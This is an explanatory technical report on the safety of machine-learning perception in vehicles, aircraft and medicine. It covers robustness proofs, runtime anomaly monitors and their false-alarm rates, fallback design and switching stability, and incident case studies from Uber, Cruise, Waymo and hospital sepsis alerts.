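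| Formal | Prove that faint noise cannot change the answer for one image | No failure anywhere in that region | Everything outside the region |
| Empirical | Fly trial approaches in low sun and rain | The complete system worked in those trials | Conditions that did not occur |

EASA's MLEAP project aimed to check whether performance remains stable when data are corrupted or naturally noisy. Its three applications suit different methods. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, so formal proof is practical. In speech recognition, a difference in accent changes a recording by more than a small numerical amount, so a proof that covers only small changes would miss the main difficulty.

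Galibert and colleagues give a target word error rate of 10% for speech recognition, regardless of noise, accent and speaking speed. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose an air traffic controller says, "Alpha one two three descend flight level one one zero", and the system writes "one zero zero" at the end. One word in ten is wrong, so the transcript meets the target, but the flight level it gives is 1,000 feet too low. Stability tests for air traffic control therefore need to count dangerous errors separately.

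The target for finding damage on aircraft is 95% accuracy. Even if the model gets all three of the project's lightning-damage test photographs right, its true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 photographs without an error, and the team would need another 59 for each kind of disturbance, such as blur or poor lighting.

### Is mathematical distance a good stand-in for fog?

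The main objection to robustness proofs is that the disturbances engineers worry about are not small in the mathematical sense. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel's brightness p with white:

p′ = (1 − d) · p + 255 · d

A fog density d of 0.3 raises the brightness of dark asphalt from 50 to about 112. This change of 62 levels is far larger than the two or eight levels that typical proofs cover.

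Raising ε to 62 would not help. The region would include the foggy image, but also images in which each pixel is brightened or darkened by up to 62 levels. Asphalt at 50 could rise to 110 while worn markings at 170 fall to 110, making the markings disappear. No model could be expected to find the runway in all these images, so no useful model could be proved stable across the whole region.

One approach is to make the fog density d the verifier's only input. The verifier then has one input instead of 10,000 pixels, and a proof covers every density from 0 to 0.3. The same method works with a network that generates images. In one of the competition's tests, five numbers control the distance of a car and the appearance of its surroundings, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly. Such proofs apply only to images that the formula or generator can produce,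 and the formula above ignores how far away each object is.

Current tools may be able to prove stability against realistic disturbances only when the disturbances are very small. Ladner and colleagues include a test in which an indoor camera moves by up to, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. A working robot vibrates much more than this.

Engineers can also prove properties that don't depend on distance. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Besides robustness, the queries check whether the estimate moves in the right direction as sensor readings change, and whether it stays within an expected range under stated conditions. An engineer can judge whether such a requirement makes sense, which is difficult with a limit on pixel changes. Seven tools settled all 62 queries and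 found violations in 17.

A third reply divides the problem in two. Miao and colleagues use a perception contract, which states for every true position of a vehicle how far the model's estimate may be off. The contract must meet two conditions:

- In every weather condition considered, the model's estimates stay within the stated limits.
- For any estimates within those limits, the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

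Researchers can prove the second condition because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. They check the first against recorded or simulated data, so the part that concerns fog still depends on testing. Miao and colleagues suggest that in the simulated cruise-control drives that remained unsafe after correction, the model's errors had exceeded the limits learned from data. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

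This division shows engineers what to measure. If the proof allows an error of 0.3 metres in the vehicle's position, they can test whether the error stays within that limit in fog. None of the replies works for an unknown object, because a verifier can vary the density of fog or the angle of a camera, but no short list of numbers describes everything that might lie on a runway.

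## How can a running system notice an abnormal input, and what should it do?

A running system also has to detect inputs that no test or proof has covered. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm if they seem abnormal. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as a handover to a person or a controlled stop. Because most monitors are statistical and make errors, the fallback has to be safe even when the alarm is false.

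### Checks on the raw input

The simplest monitors compare each measurement with its permitted range. For images, Cima and colleagues propose measuring average brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the grey levels) and entropy, which is low when an image has little texture. Engineers can also calculate these for separate parts of an image, since glare may hide an aircraft in one corner while the values for the whole image stay normal. The check should come before any automatic correction. If software first brightens a very dark image, it passes the check but still lacks the detail lost in the dark.

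Consistency checks compare measurements with each other. In the earlier braking example, the radar loses the closing speed and the software fills in zero, which is within the permitted range. But if the distance falls from 40 to 38 metres in a tenth of a second, the car is closing at (40 − 38)/0.1 = 20 metres per second, so the zero must be wrong.

### Scores from neural networks

Other monitors calculate how unusual an input looks to a neural network. The oldest score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any category. The energy score uses the raw scores s_k from which the model calculates those probabilities:

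E(x) = −log Σ exp(s_k(x))

Suppose a familiar image scores 10 for "runway" and 5 for "no runway", while an unfamiliar one scores 3 and −2. The confidence is 99.3% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −3, and the higher value marks the unfamiliar image. Using energy this way works if unfamiliar content produces a weaker signal, as Kang and colleagues found on average. It can fail if the software mistakenly skips dividing pixel values by 255, because the larger inputs can raise the scores and lower the energy.

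Feature-based monitors use z, the list of activations in one of the network's layers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the nearest category's mean μ_c:

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations normally vary. If they vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference first divided by that activation's standard deviation. A difference of 5 then adds 25 for an activation with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10.

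A system can estimate the density of its training data and flag inputs that fall where the density is low. To estimate density, Schmidt and colleagues use the squared distance to the 50th-nearest training image or fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training images. However, high density doesn't guarantee that an input is normal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Similarly, a density model of photographs may assign a high probability to a blank grey image.

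Engineers can also run M models and measure their disagreement:

V(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))²

Here f̄ is the average of the models' outputs. An autoencoder rebuilds an image x as x̂, and the reconstruction error is ‖x − x̂‖². This error can also guide a search through recordings. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) says that methods based on this error tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

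| Layer | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Pixel values above the maximum | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000; snow, if the ODD has no parameter for it |
| Consistency check | Frozen video; a closing speed of zero while the distance shrinks | Faults that affect every sensor in the same way |
| Confidence | Images between two known categories | Confident errors |
| Energy | Faint or unrecognisable content | Inputs with inflated values |
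| Feature distance or density | A new camera, a new city, heavy weather | Objects that the network represents like familiar ones |
| Disagreement | Inputs for which the training data left the answer open | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Reconstruction error | Unfamiliar shapes, corrupted areas | Unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild |

### Conformal thresholds

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, choose one that limits the rate of false alarms. Engineers set aside n normal inputs that they didn't use in training and calculate the score of each. For a new input with score s, they compute

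p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p ≤ α. With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, the alarm sounds if at most nine of them score as high as the new image. If the new image is normal too, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 1,000 images would not change the probabilities. Calibration images from summer and a new image from autumn may violate this assumption. Successive video frames, which resemble each other, also violate it. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that ignored the image and raised an alarm at random 1% of the time would satisfy it but be useless.

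The limit also applies only to the average over all normal inputs. In the runway example, low sun and rain occur together in 0.5% of images, so a monitor could reject every one of them and stay within its 1% limit. Calibrating separately for this condition would help, but p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), which is about 2% with the team's 50 images, so an alarm set at 1% would never sound.

Another conformal method returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, under the same assumption. If the set for an image includes both "runway" and "taxiway", that is a reason for the system not to act on either.

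### How good are current detectors?

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one. A coin toss would achieve 50%. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 23 detectors on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection. These are four of them:

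| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 93.9% |

PRISM, the paper's own method, had the best average. It combines features from several layers and multiplies a Mahalanobis distance along the main directions in which training images vary by the size of the part outside those directions. The energy score reached only 26% on images of wheat, so foreign items usually scored as more normal than wheat.

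FPR95 is a stricter measure that gives the rate of one kind of error when the other is held at 5%. In *AOE* (2026), it is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. In road-obstacle tests, it is usually the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when it flags 95% of abnormal ones. PRISM's FPR95 was 24% on average and 36% on ImageNet photographs.

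Detection is harder when the unknown object resembles a known one. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector combining images and text has an AUROC of 96.7% on pictures of textures but 84.2% on NINCO, a set of objects chosen to resemble ImageNet's categories.

Retraining the model can also weaken its monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of the same network that differed only in how they were trained. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined. The decline was slight on average but pronounced for some detectors, so a team that improves its model should test the monitor again.

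On the road, a detector also has to locate the object. Confidence and Mahalanobis scores do this badly, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). Newer methods do much better, but none is best on every test set. One measure is average precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, averaged over different thresholds. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report an average precision of 96.6% on one set of road anomalies, where an older method, PixOOD, reached 68.9%. On another set, with small obstacles, PixOOD reached 93.6% and LARAD 77.8%.

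Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors look for unfamiliar textures and so miss familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They trained LARAD on more than 6,000 street images in which they moved ordinary background objects onto the road.

### Detecting fog

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether a monitor can recognise that a whole scene has changed. They trained on Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather, and measured how well several scores separated its images from others:

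| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, mixture of normal distributions | AUROC, average pixel uncertainty (U3HS) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9% | 29.5% |
| Artificial rain on Cityscapes | 99.1% | 44.6% |
| Artificial fog on Cityscapes | 84.5% | 50.2% |

The U3HS network divides an image into objects and estimates its own uncertainty for every pixel. Averaging that uncertainty over the image worked worse than chance on three of the four datasets. Reversing the average score would have helped with the Indian roads, but engineers couldn't have known that in advance.

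The near-perfect results for the density estimate probably overstate how well it recognises weather. The Indian and real bad-weather images were taken in other places with other cameras, so a detector that recognised only the camera could do just as well. The images with artificial rain and fog are a fairer test because the underlying photographs are the same.

To simulate sensor failures, Schmidt and colleagues painted white boxes onto the images. Detection improved with the size of the box. The detector didn't reliably find boxes covering less than 0.7% of the image, which the researchers left out, so it would almost certainly miss a single dead pixel.

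They argue that failing to detect light fog matters little because light fog does little harm. On Cityscapes, the monitor's AUROC rose from 67.8% in the lightest fog to 98.5% in the densest, while the accuracy of P2F, a second network, fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. They also ran a harder test on Lost and Found, a set of images with small obstacles on the road, to which they added artificial fog. The table shows how well the monitor detected the fog and how well each network found the obstacles.

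| Fog density | Fog monitor, AUROC | U3HS, average precision | U3HS, FPR95 | P2F, average precision | P2F, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% | 26.1% | 66.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 60.5% | 51.7% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 70.3% | 49.6% | 43.8% | 68.2% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.2% | 50.1% | 40.8% | 69.6% | 17.6% |

These figures weaken the argument. Most of the drop in U3HS's performance came with the lightest fog, when the monitor was only slightly better than chance. P2F found obstacles about as well in dense fog as in clear air, so an alarm would have rejected images that P2F could handle. The monitor measured only how unusual an image was, not how well a network could handle it.

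### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of abnormal inputs, raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones, and one input in 10,000 is abnormal. Out of a million inputs, 100 are abnormal and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are right is

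95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

With ten images per second, a false alarm would occur about every ten seconds.

De Martino and colleagues found an extreme example on the Lost and Found dataset. Their version of PixOOD had an average precision of 87.5% under the usual scoring, which ignores everything except the road, but only 0.2% when they scored the whole image, including sky, buildings and vegetation. A vehicle can also limit its search to the road, but only if it identifies the road correctly.

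Requiring an alarm in several successive frames helps if false alarms are independent from frame to frame. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that an abnormal situation lasts at least three frames and that detections are also independent.

| Rule | Abnormal situations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Two frames in a row | 90% | 0.01% | 47% |
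| Three in a row | 86% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Three in a row; a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame | 86% | 0.25% | 3.3% |
| The same with a 90% chance | 86% | 0.81% | 1.0% |

Correlation between errors removes almost all of the benefit, as it undermined the sign detector's six-out-of-twelve rule. Cima and colleagues expect errors to persist where training data are scarce, but not where the errors depend on exact pixel values. For example, a monitor that mistakes low sun for a fault will keep doing so as long as the sun shines into the camera.

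Confirmation also takes time. At ten images per second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in between. If the alarm required ten frames, the car would travel 27 metres between the first and the last. A fault that lasts only one frame would never trigger the alarm, although the vehicle might already have acted on it.

### Leaving out what nobody asked for

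Some systems use a language model to interpret images or reports, and the model's instructions can affect whether it mentions anything unexpected. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always reported the life-threatening finding when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

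In a second experiment, Shin placed a star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star, although it usually did when asked to describe everything in the image. Among larger models tested on some of the written cases, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. When a model given a narrow task mentions no other problem, that is therefore poor evidence that there is none. The models may still have processed the finding and left it out because they were following the instruction, which is often what the user wants.

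A second model, prompted to look for anything important the first had left out, identified the finding in all 24 cases that had one. On 24 cases without such a finding, it raised three false alerts. At these rates, if one scan in 1,000 contained a dangerous extra finding, fewer than 1% of the second model's alerts would be correct.

### Limits on recognising the unknown

A monitor that accepts 99% of normal inputs may also accept every example of some unknown kind of abnormal input. Normal data alone can't rule this out. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath showed in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which abnormal inputs matter.

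Such assumptions may not carry over to other settings. One detector in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison used examples of abnormal images to decide how much weight to give each layer. Its average AUROC was 98.4% on medical images but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

A detector can also miss an unfamiliar input because the network hasn't learned the features that set it apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs resembled those for cats. In other tests, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing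 those features required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

The opposite error is to reject rare inputs that the model handles well. Suppose the retrained runway model is right on 98% of images with low sun and rain. A monitor that rejects them all discards 49 correct answers for every wrong one it prevents. Engineers can include more of these images in the calibration set, or train the monitor to predict the model's errors instead of how unusual the input is. The second approach requires examples of those errors, which don't exist for objects that nobody has encountered.

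### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to reject one output and continue with a prediction based on earlier outputs. This suits a single corrupted image. If the fault lasts, the prediction soon becomes unreliable, since a car can travel 20 metres in one second.

Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to react. In the braking example, the car reaches the lorry in two seconds, which is too short for someone who first has to look up and understand the situation. People also learn to ignore a monitor that often gives false alarms.

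A third possibility is to switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unusual. The designers did not rely on the autoencoder for safety.

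Cima and colleagues doubt that such designs can generally replace assurance of the network itself. Recognising danger may be as difficult as the original task, so the effort might be better spent on the main system. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal failures, which could still be frequent. The objection about difficulty is strongest for detecting other traffic, which needs a capable vision system. It is weaker for the taxiing aircraft, because checking its position against a map is much simpler than interpreting an image.

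The system can also continue more cautiously. Miao and colleagues, for example, made a cruise control act on the most dangerous state consistent with the model's estimate. If the model estimates that a car is 40 metres ahead but a second network gives a range of 28 to 45 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 28 metres ahead. This protects the vehicle only if that range contains the true state, which it did for 91.2% of the test data.

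The best response depends on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose stopping on a motorway causes a crash one time in 10,000, while driving on causes a crash one time in 200 if the input really is abnormal. If 0.9% of alarms are correct, driving on after an alarm causes a crash about one time in 22,000, so stopping is more dangerous. If 99% are correct, driving on causes a crash about one time in 200, and stopping is far safer.

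### When switching causes instability

A score near the threshold can make the system switch back and forth between normal operation and the fallback. If the threshold is 0.80 and successive scores are 0.79, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.77, the system switches four times in less than half a second. The fallback can also cause the switching. For example, slowing a car down reduces motion blur, which ends the alarm. The car then speeds up and the blur returns.

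Rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if both controllers are stable. Let u be its sideways error and v its heading error, and take two invented controllers that change the errors at each step as follows:

Controller A: u → 2v, v → 0

Controller B: u → 0, v → 2u

Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. For example, A turns (0, 0.1) into (0.2, 0) and then into (0, 0). If the system instead alternates between A and B from the same error, the error doubles at every step, becoming (0.2, 0), (0, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and then (0, 1.6).

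Hysteresis uses two thresholds to prevent small fluctuations from causing switches. The system might enter the fallback when the score rises above 0.80 and leave it only when the score falls below 0.60, so the five scores given earlier would cause one switch instead of four. Engineers can also require the system to stay with a controller for a minimum time. Two steps would be enough in the example with A and B. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse proved in 1999 that, under fairly general conditions, switching between stable controllers is safe if it is slow enough on average.

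Both remedies keep the car in the fallback for longer than necessary. The delay should apply mainly to the return to normal speed, so that the system can still react quickly to a new danger. Hysteresis fails if the fallback itself changes the score by more than the gap between the thresholds. If slowing down lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.55, the car will still alternate between the two speeds, only less often.

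### When stopping is unsafe

Cima and colleagues point out that stopping a ground vehicle as a last resort may not be the safest option on a motorway or a runway. A car that stops on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. If the runway system fails during an approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again, provided it has enough fuel and a clear path.

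The fallback may also depend on the equipment that has just failed. To stop on the hard shoulder, a car has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and change lanes. If glare has blinded the only camera facing that way, the car can't do this safely, and braking in its lane may be the only option. So engineers have to test each fallback under the faults that trigger it, as well as in clear weather with every sensor working.

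## What happened when safety-critical systems met unusual inputs?

Investigators have reconstructed some failures of automated systems to a fraction of a second. In several, the sensors detected the danger in time, but harm came from how the software used that information or from the people supervising the system. The most detailed accounts concern cars, because US rules require companies to report serious crashes and file recalls. Most of the medical evidence comes from researchers who chose to study a system in use.

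### A woman pushing a bicycle, Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lights. Uber allowed tests at night, on urban roads and at up to 45 mph, so these conditions were within the system's operational design domain (ODD).

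The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system then changed its mind about her several times:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
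|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
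| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These changes of label did so much harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. When she stayed labeled as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow her lane. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had to classify them as pedestrians continuously and use their measured speed.

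At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. They expected the operator to act instead, but the system didn't warn her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system still couldn't prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

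A rough calculation shows how much the braking limits affected the impact speed. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (about 43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking at once but increased its deceleration at only 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. This ignores any delay in the brakes and the woman's movement, which could have taken her out of the way.

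Volvo's simulations suggest that such small gains in time were important. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement, Volvo's system would have prevented the collision by slowing the car enough for her to step clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

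The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with two people per car and a maximum speed of 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

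### A pedestrian thrown into the lane, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned reports from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a single timeline from the two reports.

The woman was crossing against a pedestrian signal when the Cruise car and a Nissan beside it had just got a green light. The Cruise car's learned prediction was that she would be out of its lane in time, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. She cleared the lane but then stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the system didn't consider that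 the two might collide. The rest took less than 12 seconds, measured here from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 s | The car loses track of her and afterwards recognises her only now and then |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
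| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had begun to brake as soon as she entered its lane. When it did brake, it was reacting to an unidentified obstacle.

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman. Koopman's timeline, drawn from the same investigation, shows that this was true only at first, because the tracking failed about a second after the Nissan hit her, when she no longer moved like a pedestrian.

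The second failure was the decision to pull over, which the car made because it had misread the collision as a light side impact. Pulling over is usually sensible after such an impact, since a stopped car blocks traffic. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote assistance staff had connected to it. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped early only because a wheel slipping against her body triggered a reduced mode of operation. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

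Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by the time the company spoke to regulators and the media. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that cars would stay in place after this kind of collision. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

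Koopman recommends treating both commissioned reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted in places. The evidence against Cruise is therefore probably more reliable than the evidence in its favour.

### School buses in Austin, 2025 and 2026

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active.

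Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, in which case the car drove on to clear the path.

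Both components could have looked fine on their own. Moving out of a bus's way is usually right, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. But the previous release had handled a school bus with flashing lights without this fault, so this is a negative flip in the behavior of the whole vehicle. A test of the prediction model alone could easily have missed it, because the harm arose only when another part of the software acted on the prediction.

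The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later incidents, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

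The car was designed to ask an assistant when it was uncertain, and it did, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. If the software had required the car to wait whenever its sensors and the assistant might disagree, it would probably have stayed put. That rule would also leave more cars blocking the road after a correct answer, so engineers would need to know how often the assistants are wrong.

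In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March. Both can be true if the November update removed one cause and later changes removed others. But the violations after the update mean that the successful validation Waymo reported before releasing it had not covered everything that could make a car pass a bus.

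### Flooded roads, San Antonio, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

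The car detected the water, so recognition was not the main problem. The filing doesn't explain why it slowed instead of stopping. Slowing may have been a compromise between stopping unnecessarily and driving into deep water. A car that stops for every large puddle on a fast road risks being hit from behind, and slowing down is reasonable when the water is shallow. But it is the wrong response when the depth is unknown and the car could be lost. If there is a 5% chance that the water is too deep, slowing down works 95% of the time and doesn't help in the remaining cases.

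Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its immediate remedy left the driving software unchanged and narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This protects passengers quickly, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur, so a car may still reach an unexpectedly flooded road and behave as it did before. Waymo said in May that it was working on further software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

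### Officers, closed lanes and dark signals

A collision on 8 May 2026 resembles the Tempe and San Francisco cases. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says its car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less formal retelling of the filing, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November.

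In the same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over a second fault (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo has stopped using freeways nationwide until it has a remedy.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it reported that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm what they have detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed and cars stopped in traffic.

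A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet, because a blackout makes the same input abnormal for every car at the same time. As an invented example, suppose each car requests help at one dark traffic signal in 50, each request takes a minute, and 20 assistants are on duty. The assistants can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If cars reach 1,000 dark signals an hour, only 20 requests arrive. But if the cars' confidence is lower that evening and they request help at every signal, 1,000 requests arrive, and a rise in traffic of just over a fifth is enough to create a queue that keeps growing.

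### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals use a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. The software alerts staff if the risk passes a threshold.

In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted many people with COVID-19, who often have a fever and breathe fast, as people with bacterial sepsis do. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals and found that the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

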